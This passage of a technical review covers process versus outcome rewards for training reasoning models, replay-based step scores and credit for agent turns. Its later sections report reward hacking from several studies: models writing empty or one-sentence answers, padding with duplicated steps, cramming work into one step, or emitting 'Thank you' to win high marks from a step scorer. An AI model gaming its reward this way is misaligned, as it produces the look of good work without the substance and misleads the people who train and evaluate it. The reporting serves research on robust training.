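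They also constructed a two-step problem in which hiding the separate rewards makes learning exponentially harder. The learner chooses one arrow from a large collection in a space with d dimensions, and one of the arrows is the target. Let x measure how closely the chosen arrow points in the target's direction. It is 1 for the target itself and below 2/3 for every other arrow. The average rewards are

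- first step: (1 + x + bonus)/3, where the bonus is x − 2/3 for the target and zero for every other arrow;
- second step: (1 − x)/3.

Adding the two rewards cancels x everywhere except in the bonus. The average total is 7/9 for the target and 2/3 for every other arrow, no matter how near or far it is.

A learner who sees the second reward can tell whether its choices are getting closer to the target, as in a game of "warmer" and "colder", and can come within γ of the best result in roughly d²/γ² attempts. A learner who sees only the total has to search through the arrows. The number of arrows can grow exponentially with d, and 100 dimensions can hold at least 640 million. The process has only two steps, so its length doesn't cause the difficulty.

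### When every step has to succeed

Many processes fail if any one step fails, rather than adding up rewards. A proof with one invalid line fails, and so does a chip with one ruined layer. Ren and Xie studied this case, where each step earns 1 or 0 and the final result is the product of those rewards.

For example, a combination lock with H two-way switches opens only if every switch is in the right position. In records of random attempts, each position of each switch appears half the time, so the coverage coefficient is only 2. But just one attempt in 2^H opens the lock, and all the others produce the same failure. Ren and Xie prove that for problems of this type, keeping the expected shortfall below 1/8 can take at least 2^(H−2) records, which is about 280 trillion for 50 steps. If someone marked each switch as right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

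They use a coefficient called κ (kappa) to measure how much a final result hides. It compares the difference between two candidate sets of step rewards with the difference between the final results they predict. For the lock, κ is at least 2^(H−1), because two combinations that disagree about one switch predict different results only when all the other switches are right. If κ and a second coefficient, for planning, are both small, the number of records needed grows only polynomially, even when the result is not a simple sum.

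The number of results needed to detect a faulty step also depends on how often the decider succeeds. The three-step task from the start also requires every step to succeed. If it had 50 steps, the coin-tosser would almost never succeed and would need about 136 million episodes with a poor first step to detect that the step was poor, instead of the 120 needed with three steps. If every later step in the 50-step task instead succeeded 99% of the time, and the first step succeeded 99% of the time when sound and 66% when poor, the same calculation would give about 90 episodes. An expert can therefore learn from final results on a long task where a beginner would learn almost nothing from them.

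*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a milder gap in the number of labelled examples needed to train a checker of reasoning chains. If no step is redundant, training on labels for whole chains takes more examples than training on labels for each step, by a factor that grows like H/ln H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, H/ln H is 6.7, and the measured ratio was also 6.7. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because the theory leaves a constant unspecified and the measurement also fits a polynomial gap like the one Jia and colleagues allow.

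### How the theorems fit together

The theorems differ in the assumption that decides the cost.

| Result | What the learner sees | Deciding assumption | Growth in the number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emadi | Pass or fail at the end | Later stages blur the grades, and the test uses no readings from in between | Exponential in the number of later stages |
| Jia and colleagues | Totals and all situations | Rewards add up, and the records cover the relevant situations | Polynomial in length |
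| Chen and colleagues, general method | Totals and all situations, from its own attempts | A single set of records could cover every policy | Polynomial in length |
| Chen and colleagues, arrow problem | Totals and all situations, from its own attempts | The informative parts of the rewards cancel, and there are exponentially many choices to cover | Exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Totals and all situations | Rewards add up, and coverage is good | Polynomial, with about one extra factor of length |
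| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Success or failure and all situations | Rewards multiply, so nearly all attempts give the same result | Exponential in length |

Emadi explains the conflict with Jia and colleagues by arguing that the coverage coefficient grows exponentially in long processes where each step may fail. This is true of some processes, such as the three-step task. When that task is lengthened to 50 steps, the coefficient for a decider who always acts soundly, measured against the coin-tosser's records, is about 15,000. But it isn't true of the three-grade table, where every grade has at least a 1% chance of following any other, so the coefficient for the grades can never exceed 100, however long the line is.

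For the two-grade line, the better explanation is that the learner has different data in the two theorems. Suppose sensors record every wafer's grade after every stage, but nobody has marked which grade is good. From 10,000 wafers, engineers can estimate how often each stage swaps the grades. Combining these estimates for the 49 later stages gives the effect of the first stage's grade on the final result, with a standard error of about 3% of its size. With only the first grades and the final results, the engineers would be looking for a gap of 1.9 percentage points with a standard error of 1.0. Nobody judges any step in either case, so the improvement comes entirely from recording the grades in between. In a factory, those readings might cost as much as checkpoints, but a written solution already shows its steps.

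The combination lock doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem either. Its result is a product, but we can rewrite it as a sum by giving no reward until the last switch and then 1 if the lock opens. The situation at the last switch must then include whether all the earlier switches were right. Only one random attempt in 2^(H−1) gets that far without a mistake, so the coverage coefficient is 2^H. The theorem doesn't apply to the product form, and its guarantee for the sum form is too weak to be useful because the coverage is exponentially poor.

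In the arrow problem the rewards do add up, but coverage is poor from the start. Any arrow could be the target, so good records would have to include every arrow reasonably often. With 640 million arrows, the best possible coefficient is 640 million. Chen and colleagues' general method requires work proportional to that coefficient, so it doesn't guarantee finding the target quickly.

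## Step scores estimated by replaying from each step

Records of long solutions contain few comparisons between steps, but replays can provide more. A language model can continue the same unfinished solution as many times as the available computing power allows. The share of these replays that succeed is an estimate of the situation's value, and no human has to mark a step.

### Counting successes

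*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses this share as the score for a step. Subtracting the share measured just before the step gives the change in value.

In the three-step task, the coin-tosser succeeds in 50.6% of replays after a sound first step and 33.75% after a poor one. Telling the two apart with 80% power takes about 130 replays of each. Ordinary attempts would be just as efficient here, because they all start from the same place and are in effect replays of the first step. Replays become useful at later steps, in situations that ordinary attempts rarely revisit. Fewer replays are needed when less of the task remains. At the third step, where the success rates are 90% and 60%, about 30 replays of each are enough, while the first step of a ten-step task needs about 1,600.

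Nine replays from every step of a ten-step solution make 90 continuations. These are half the length of a full solution on average, so they take about as much compute as 45 solutions. A binary search for the first wrong step takes less. It starts with replays from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the right answer, the search treats every step up to that point as correct and moves to the second half. Otherwise it moves to the first half. A 64-step solution needs six rounds of replays instead of 64, but if the model recovers from a wrong step and reaches the right answer, the search treats that step as correct.

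### Scoring the change in value

Raw values are poor scores for steps because they include the prospects the decider had before taking the step. The table ranks the six possible steps in the three-step task by the value each leads to under the coin-tosser's policy.

| Step | Value after choosing it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound third step | 0.9 | +0.15 |
| Sound second step | 0.675 | +0.1125 |
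| Poor third step | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| Sound first step | 0.506 | +0.084 |
| Poor second step | 0.45 | −0.1125 |
| Poor first step | 0.3375 | −0.084 |

The poor third step is the most harmful choice in the table, yet it outranks the sound first step because anyone who gets that far already has a 75% chance of success, and a poor step still leaves 60%. Values and advantages always give the same ranking among steps from the same situation. The problem arises when a method compares or adds up scores from different situations.

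*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from *beam search*, in which a model keeps a few promising unfinished solutions, tries several next steps from each, and again keeps the most promising. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks steps only by the resulting chance of success, called the value, keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. That can be reasonable, since the strong position may still be the most likely to succeed, and a search with room for every candidate would keep both. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank by the value plus a multiple of the change in it.

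### Why any policy's advantage will do

Jia and colleagues, whose theorem on learning from totals assumed that rewards add up, also proved that the advantage under any reference policy is a valid reward for steps. The result follows from the skill and luck identity. Suppose one decider's episodes are measured against another policy's values. The luck terms average zero, so the identity becomes

average sum of advantages = decider's average result − reference policy's average result.

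The last term is the same whatever the decider does, so the policy that earns the most total advantage also has the best average result, even if the reference policy is bad.

Raw values have no such guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the decider first goes left or right, which earns nothing, and then makes a second choice. The second choice earns 1 or 0 on the left, and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The reference policy makes the worse second choice on both sides, so under that policy, going left has a value of 0 and going right has a value of 1/2.

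| Route, with the better second choice | Actual result | Sum of raw values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of raw values goes right and loses 1/3, because the sum counts the prospects on the right twice, once on arrival and again at the second choice. The same double counting rewards padding. Setlur and colleagues found that training on a strong solver's raw values produced models that only rephrased the question, since a strong solver can still succeed after any number of rephrasings.

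Errors in estimated advantages can accumulate. If the learner finds the best policy for its estimated scores, Jia and colleagues' bound says its shortfall is at most 2H√(Cε), where H is the number of steps, ε is the average squared error of the scores and C measures how well the scored steps cover those that any policy might take. With ten steps, C = 2 and a typical error of 0.01 per step, the shortfall could be as large as 0.28 in the worst case. Advantages therefore have to be estimated accurately, even though they are a valid kind of reward.

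### Whose replays to count

Some reference policies are much more informative than others. Setlur and colleagues point out that when a model's replays come from the model itself, the advantages push its training in the same average direction as final results alone. Such replays can still reduce noise, but Setlur and colleagues instead used a separate policy, which they call a *prover*, to continue the solutions.

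Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the model try K continuations and count a success if any is right.

| Continuations (K) | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 97% | 3 points |

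A very strong prover succeeds after both steps and a very weak one fails after both, so neither prover's results show which step is better. In Setlur and colleagues' searches with a small model from Google's Gemma 2 family, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. The steps that are good for the prover must also be broadly good for the model, because a step that only a much stronger prover can build on doesn't help the model.

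Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH, the collection of competition problems, with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with their scores was more than 8% more accurate than picking among complete solutions with an answer-trained scorer, but that comparison changed both the search method and the scores. In a fairer comparison, beam search with the new scores used computing about eight times as efficiently as beam search with raw values. When the scores were used to train the two smaller models, accuracy was more than 7% higher than with an answer-trained scorer alone, and the models needed about a sixth as many samples. Earlier automatic step scorers had gained only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice even for training the 9-billion-parameter model, so the prover can be weaker than the model it helps train.

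### Replays in place of a critic

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did use the model's own replays, so their experiment shows how much it helps to reduce noise and bias in the value estimates. They started from PPO, a common training method that relies on a critic, and replaced the critic's estimates with the average of nine replays from each step. This average is unbiased no matter how few replays there are. They kept every other setting as they had tuned it for PPO.

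To check the critic's accuracy, they ran 256 replays from each step and treated the average result as the true value. The critic's estimates were within 0.05 of that value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for estimates from the nine replays. For most of the training, the critic was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

Nine replays cannot be that accurate when the true value is 0.5, because the nearest possible averages, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by more than 0.05. Most situations therefore probably had values close to 0 or 1, where a few replays are enough. This fits another finding by Kazemnejad and colleagues, that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

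Replays made each training update up to five times slower for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to two times slower for one with 7 billion. But the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, and the larger one did so in about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time. Both models are small by current standards, but the design isolates the effect of better value estimates well.

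Emadi attributes the critic's failure to the loss of information about early steps, which no learning method could repair. Kazemnejad and colleagues' measurements don't fit this explanation well, because the critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the final result should be most informative. They suspect that the critic had memorized typical openings and could not handle the greater variety of later steps.

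### A promising step can be wrong

Replaying from a step estimates how likely the solver is to succeed from there, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step scores high if the solver tends to correct it later, and an excellent opening scores low if the solver is too weak to finish. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote that the term "process reward model" covers both scorers that estimate the chance of success and scorers that judge validity.

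More replays don't remove the difference. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to label a step from its replays. A soft label is the share of replays that succeed, and a hard label is "correct" if at least one succeeds. If a model repairs a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the hard label wrongly calls that step correct 57% of the time with 8 replays and 97% of the time with 32. Using fewer replays can cause the opposite error. If a correct step on a hard problem leads to success only 2% of the time, the hard label from 8 replays calls it incorrect 85% of the time.

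*SCAN* (2025) attributes this kind of error mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that when a step is labelled correct because of very few successes, those successes often come from accidents such as later self-correction. Such steps act like wrong steps labelled as correct, and training on them does harm. As one remedy, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines replays with a language model that judges each step directly.

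Whether this counts as an error depends on what the scores are for. Setlur and colleagues want more right answers, and they argue that a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach one. Someone checking a proof or looking for the line where a calculation went wrong needs to know whether each step is valid, which a high chance of recovery doesn't establish.

### Learning validity from final answers

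In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the advantage theorem) tried to learn validity from final answers without replays. They assume that a solution fails if and only if it contains a mistake. Their scorer reads the solution up to each step t and estimates the probability pₜ that a mistake has already occurred. To train it, they combine these probabilities into one prediction of whether the solution fails and compare that with whether the final answer was wrong.

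The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest. When the researchers tried this, the scorer learned to judge only the finished solution and gave every earlier step the same useless score. The last reading covers the whole solution, so the scorer could predict the answer without the others. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average,

prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ proportional to e^(pₜ/α).

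Every step gets some weight, but steps with higher probabilities get more. For example, if the four steps in a solution have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. The prediction approaches the maximum, 0.9, as α gets very small, and the plain average, 0.5, as α gets very large.

The scorer can locate mistakes this way because correct openings also occur in successful solutions, so flagging them would make it predict failure for those solutions too. The researchers prove that, for a small enough α, the true labels uniquely minimize the expected training error. The proof requires that no set of correct openings appears almost exclusively in failed solutions. If the model never solves a problem, the scorer can't tell that problem's correct openings from its wrong ones, because both appear only in failed solutions.

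The table compares scorers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column is a score out of 100 for finding the first mistake in a solution, or recognizing that there is none. The last column is the share of MATH problems answered correctly when the scorer picks one of 8, 32 or 64 solutions, averaged over three solvers.

| Training method | Finding the first mistake | Picking a right answer |
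|---|---|---|
| Hard replay labels | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| Replay labels with noise reduction (SCAN) | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| Ranking of values (PQM) | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| Final answers, weighted average | 40.2 | 55.2% |

Majority voting picked a right answer 50.2% of the time. The scorer trained on hard replay labels was almost as good as the new one at picking answers but much worse at finding mistakes, as one would expect if replays measure a step's chance of leading to a right answer. PQM fits this explanation less well, because it also relies on replays but found mistakes nearly as well as the new method. It learns how steps should rank instead of using each replay count to label a step right or wrong.

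PQM also did better on the two hardest of the four problem sets. The researchers chose α = 1 using one of the other two, so the new method's score on that set is slightly inflated. In a separate experiment with human-marked solutions, the new method nearly matched a scorer trained on every step label. But the verdict on each solution in that experiment came from the human marks, so no solution could pass because of a lucky answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues concede that with ordinary final-answer checks, lucky answers break their assumption, and that scorers trained on human step labels are still better.

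### Credit for each turn of an agent

An AI agent that uses tools works in turns, in each of which it writes a response, perhaps calls a search engine or a database, and reads the reply. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a common form of GRPO for agents in which all the turns of an attempt still share one score, but the average result counts each attempt once per turn. If a two-turn attempt succeeds and scores 1, and an eight-turn attempt fails and scores 0, the average is 0.2. Before rescaling, each turn of the successful attempt gets +0.8 and each turn of the failed one gets −0.2, even if its search found the right document.

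Replays could correct this, but at nine per turn, a 64-turn task would take as much computing as about 290 extra attempts. Some methods therefore learn the values instead. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to estimate values for whole turns and for the individual tokens within them. It credits each turn according to that turn's advantage, then raises or lowers the credit of single tokens around the average for that response, so it can discourage a phrase within a good turn. To save computing, the critic keeps only the early layers of the language model it starts from. *TRACE* (2026) also gives credit turn by turn, at the boundaries between tool calls, while keeping the final answer check.

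In written mathematics, the luck terms of Pan and Schölkopf are zero, so the change in value equals the advantage. Tool replies can make these terms nonzero, and then the two quantities differ. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success, and a sensible search raises its expected chance to 60%, but the results turn out to be useless and leave it at 40%. The change in value is −0.1, the sum of an advantage of +0.1 and a luck term of −0.2. Running the search again helps separate advantage from luck only if the reply varies. If the database always returns the same page, the bad luck came from the agent not knowing what the page contained, and an evaluator would have to average over other tasks that looked the same to the agent at that point.

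*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) questions whether more precise credit is practical for these agents. A program that checks each turn by looking for changes in a database or file system misses turns that only read or explore. The paper measures how much a checker can detect on a scale where 1 is everything, and the best of the common benchmarks reached about 0.4. It concludes that without a trained judge or known correct labels, one has to fall back on equal credit for every turn. In principle, replays and learned values can credit the turns such a program misses, because reading the right file raises the chance of success even though it changes nothing in the file system.

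### What parallel replays can add

Replays from one starting point may succeed or fail together. If each pair of results has correlation ρ, Emadi shows that W replays are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As W grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, ten replays are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. For the same reason, replays extend the critical horizon only a little. If each later stage preserves at most 90% of the signal, a fivefold gain adds about 15 stages.

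The cap doesn't apply when each replay is sampled independently from exactly the same situation under a fixed policy. Emadi shows that the results are then uncorrelated, so the variance of their average keeps falling in proportion to 1/W. If the aim is to value the particular text that the replays share, an early mistake in it is part of what they should measure, although Emadi lists such a mistake as one source of correlation. Correlation becomes a problem when replays share something accidental, such as an hour-long search engine outage, or when an evaluator wants to draw conclusions beyond the one text.

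For example, suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a solution method works in general, and half of the openings that use it lead to success 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Two replays from the same opening then have a correlation of 0.16, so 100 replays from one opening estimate the method's success rate about as precisely as six independent solutions. Ten replays from each of ten openings are equivalent to about 41 independent solutions, and one replay from each of 100 openings is equivalent to 100.

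Setlur and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they collected training data for their scorer. With a small budget, covering more solutions helped more than replaying each step more often. The reverse was true with a large budget, because the remaining problem was noise in the individual labels.

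## Models trained against an imperfect step scorer

A step scorer can help someone choose between finished solutions or supply the reward in training. Using it in training is riskier. The model writes solutions, the scorer marks the steps, and the model becomes more likely to write steps like those with high marks. If the scorer overrates some kind of step, the model writes more steps of that kind, whether or not they are right. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

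Suppose a scorer overrates a habit that appears in one solution in 1,000. A check of 100 ordinary solutions would probably miss it. But if each round of training doubles the odds of the habit, it will appear in about half of all solutions after ten rounds. Larger batches don't help, because the error is a bias and doesn't average out. In poker, analysts could make any player look good by tuning value estimates to a fixed set of hands. Training does the reverse, tuning the solutions to a fixed scorer.

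### Random and systematic errors

A scorer's random errors can also do harm. Suppose a scorer judges each step correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it rejects any solution in which it finds a fault. A flawless 50-step solution then passes with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To pass 90% of such solutions, the scorer could misjudge only about one step in 475.

Repeated readings can fix this problem if the errors are independent from one reading to the next, but they would not remove systematic errors. With independent errors, taking the majority of five readings of each step cuts the scorer's error rate per step from 5% to about 0.12%, and the scorer then flags only 6% of flawless solutions.

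### High marks for empty answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using step scores as the only reward. They did this twice, with a different public scorer each time.

The first scorer estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the model never solved more than 3–4% of the problems. The second scorer looks for mistakes, and the reward was the lowest score in the solution. This reward reached the maximum of 1 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and so no mistake for the scorer to find.

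To find out what the first scorer was rewarding, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, because accuracy hardly changed during training.

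The problems in this test were far too hard for such a small model, so real attempts to solve them rarely led to a right answer. But reward hacking also occurs in less extreme conditions and takes other forms. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that padded their solutions with extra steps when the average step mark made up 40% of the reward. Under another reward, models reduced their solutions to a single step. Some models attempted the assigned problem and then added a different, solved problem, and the scorer gave the whole response full marks. A trained scorer of whole solutions was also vulnerable, though training against it went smoothly for about 400 training steps before suddenly collapsing.

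*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a scorer trained on step labels with one trained without them. Models learned to exploit both scorers, but much later with the one trained without labels. After a change that stopped trivial answers, the model put its entire solution into one long step, so the scorer had no separate steps to mark.

### Rewarding steps that match a worked solution

Steps can also be marked without a trained scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul compared the calculations in each step with those in a worked solution. They trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The process reward was the proportion of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the worked one. The outcome reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Three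 further versions mixed the two rewards.

| Reward | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning | Steps matching the worked solution | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 64% | 6.49 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 84% | 3.49 |
| 0.5 process, 0.5 outcome | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 77% | 3.64 |
| 0.1 process, 0.9 outcome | 49.30% | – | – | – |

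In the paper's table, process rewards alone gave the most right answers but the worst reasoning and the longest solutions. This contradicts the abstract, which says they improved step validity and brought lengths closer to those of the worked solutions. The 0.9 to 0.1 mixture scored less than three points lower on accuracy and did best on all the other measures.

Accuracy may be higher partly because step marks still provide feedback when every answer is wrong. The model made five attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem one time in ten, all five attempts fail 59% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the outcome reward. The process reward also includes much of the outcome, because the last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer.

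The extra length may be a mild case of reward hacking. If three of a solution's four steps match, the solution scores 75%. Writing one of the matching steps four more times raises the score to seven out of eight, or 88%. Palandye and colleagues saw duplicated steps, which the length penalty evidently did not prevent.

With 1,319 test questions, the ten-point gap in accuracy is too large to be due to the choice of questions. But each reward had only one training run, and another run might have given a different gap. This also makes it hard to interpret the poor result of the 0.1 to 0.9 mixture, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. The measures of reasoning are weaker still, because they come from only 45 questions. On those questions, the model trained only to match the worked steps matched fewer of them than the untrained model (64% against 79%), which is hard to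 explain.

The advantage in accuracy may not carry over to larger models or trained scorers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared step scores alone with final answers alone on three models, averaging the results over five mathematics tests. Step scores did better by 1.8 and 1.0 points on the two 7-billion-parameter models and worse by 0.3 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 2022 comparison on GSM8K also found little difference in final answers. The ten-point gap in the experiment with the small model therefore shows that accurate step marks can help a weak solver, but it doesn't reliably predict how much other models would gain.

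### Why DeepSeek trained R1 on final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome feedback for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which was trained with two rules. One rewarded correct answers and programs that passed their tests, and the other rewarded use of the required format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

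DeepSeek had tried step scorers and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, the company considered reward hacking inevitable with a trained scorer, and retraining the scorer to keep up would take more computing and complicate the process.

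DeepSeek's objections were practical. The company found step scorers useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computing in large-scale training. It also cautioned that its failed attempt did not prove the approach unworkable.

The third objection applies to any trained scorer, including one that judges only results. DeepSeek used trained scorers of helpfulness and safety for R1's general conversation, where no rule can check the answer. In the final stage, it limited this preference-based reward to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

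DeepSeek also reported that models rewarded for correct final answers still often produced invalid proofs, and often accepted obviously flawed proofs as correct (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, November 2025). The team therefore trained a model to judge the reasoning, but it gives one score to a whole proof instead of marking every step. This avoids the first of the three difficulties, since nobody has to define a step.

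### Adding up the marks

Even perfectly accurate step marks can reward the wrong thing if the training method adds them up. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, which looks almost perfect. But if the process fails whenever any step fails, it succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Adding up step scores can also rank solvers in the wrong order. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if all 100 steps are right. One solver always gets exactly 99 right, so it never succeeds. Another gets all 100 right in 60% of its attempts and 95 right in the rest, for an average of 98. The first solver scores higher on average, although only the second ever succeeds.

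This does not contradict the earlier result that adding up advantages is safe, because a fatal step has a large negative advantage but loses only one point when steps are marked for validity.

Multiplying the marks gives the right target when every step has to be correct, but it gives a weak solver little to learn from. If each of H steps is right with probability p, the expected sum of the marks is Hp and the chance of complete success is p^H. A small improvement in p raises the chance of complete success by only p^(H−1) times as much as it raises the expected sum. With 100 steps, this factor is 0.37 for a solver that gets 99% of steps right, but 0.006 for one that gets 95% right.

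Emadi therefore proposes starting with the sum and gradually moving to the product as the solver improves. The mixed target is

(1 − λ) × expected sum + λ × chance of complete success,

where λ rises from 0 towards 1. As long as the two parts don't pull in opposite directions, the learning signal keeps at least a share 1 − λ of the strength it would have under the sum alone. The schedule solves the problem of combining correct marks, but it would still reward whatever a faulty scorer overrates.

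### Taking the lowest mark

Another option is to judge a solution by its lowest-marked step. If every mark is 0 or 1, this gives the same result as multiplying the marks. With graded marks, the product shrinks as a solution gets longer, but the lowest mark falls only if a new step is marked below all the earlier ones.

In ordinary training, the credit for a step is its own mark plus all the marks that follow. Cheng and colleagues replaced this total with the lowest mark from that step onward, and gave no credit or blame to anything after the worst step. The invented example below shows the difference, before any average is subtracted.

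| Step | Mark | Credit from adding | Credit from the lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Announces a plan | +1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Makes a wrong substitution | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Continues from the wrong result | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Adding up the step marks rewards the opening of a failed solution, so a model can learn to write openings and stop before it does any mathematics. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen. When they added the marks, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% over the five tests, down from 39.5% at the start. When they used the lowest mark instead, the same model was still improving long after that, and its best saved version averaged 49.3%. It reached a given accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps needed when only final answers were marked.

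At step 270, however, the model trained on the lowest mark began to exploit the scorer too. It wrote irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The scorer marks each step using only the text so far, with no information about whether more will follow, so it gave these responses high marks. The model in Tiwari and colleagues' second run also got full marks this way, because an answer that attempts nothing has no bad step.

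Scoring a solution by its lowest mark also rewards a model for writing fewer steps. The scorer that is right on 95% of steps would pass 77% of flawless five-step solutions but only 8% of flawless fifty-step ones, so a model could do much better by packing the same work into fewer, longer steps. Cheng and colleagues found another cause of the same behaviour. One version of their method compared each solution with an average calculated per step, which penalized solutions with more steps. The model ended up writing a single enormous step, and they fixed this by calculating the average per token.

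### Anchoring the marks to final answers

Checking final answers against known ones can limit how much a model gains by exploiting the step scorer's errors. Cheng and colleagues added final-answer rewards for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used only step scores for the rest. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics.

| Reward | Average over five tests | Training |
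|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | – |
| Added step marks, with or without answers for 10% of problems | About 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Final answers for all problems | 48.3% | Stable |
| Lowest step mark | 49.3% | Reward hacking from step 270 |
| Lowest step mark, with answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% | Stable |

The final answers helped only when the method for combining step marks was already reasonable. They did not prevent the collapse with added marks.

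Almost all of the five-point advantage over final answers alone comes from one test of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four tests was only 0.6 points. The evidence is stronger for a general-purpose model of the same size, which gained 3.8 points on average and improved on four of the five tests.

An anchor can also fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step marks, the general-purpose model's training collapsed at step 365. The cause was a batch of long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker had accepted as correct. The model learned the repetition in only about five updates. Giving such solutions no reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the researchers' test for repetition missed.

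*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, April 2026) introduces PROGRS, a method that uses the final answer to decide how the step scores count. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives ordinary credit for its result plus a bonus based on its step scores. Right attempts keep their full step score as a bonus. For wrong attempts, the method first subtracts the average step score of all the wrong attempts at that problem, so their bonuses average zero.

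In one of their examples, a model had to find the largest value of a fraction in four variables. It wrongly assumed that the variables were all equal, then argued clearly from there. The solution got a step score of 0.736, while the wrong attempts averaged 0.643. Its bonus was the difference, only 0.093, which was enough to rank it above other failures but not to match a right answer.

PROGRS also lowers the score when the marks fluctuate within a run of three steps. Three marks of 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but marks of 1.0, 0.7 and 1.0, which have the same average, give about 0.75. The table shows what each part contributed when a 1.5-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each training problem.

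| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 68.4% | 48.8% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for fluctuating marks | 71.8% | 50.5% |
| PROGRS without subtracting the average | 67.8% | 54.0% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and AMC 2023 is a school math competition. Doubling the number of attempts raised the results of training on final answers to only 69.7% on MATH-500 and 52.0% on AMC 2023. Without the subtraction, the step scores made results worse on MATH-500 but still improved them on AMC 2023.

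Rezaei Ravari and colleagues explain the subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the average training signal. This appears to be a mistake. Subtracting the same number from every attempt would leave the average signal unchanged, but they subtract it only from the wrong ones. If m is the average step score of the wrong attempts, their adjusted score equals

raw step score + m × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) − m.

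The last term is the same for every attempt at a problem and has almost no effect. The middle term is an extra reward for right answers, and m averaged about 0.56 in the paper's data. PROGRS therefore works partly by giving final answers more weight. The paper's other results fit this explanation. With four attempts per problem, subtracting a single average from right and wrong attempts alike gave 63.8% on MATH-500, against 74.1% for PROGRS.

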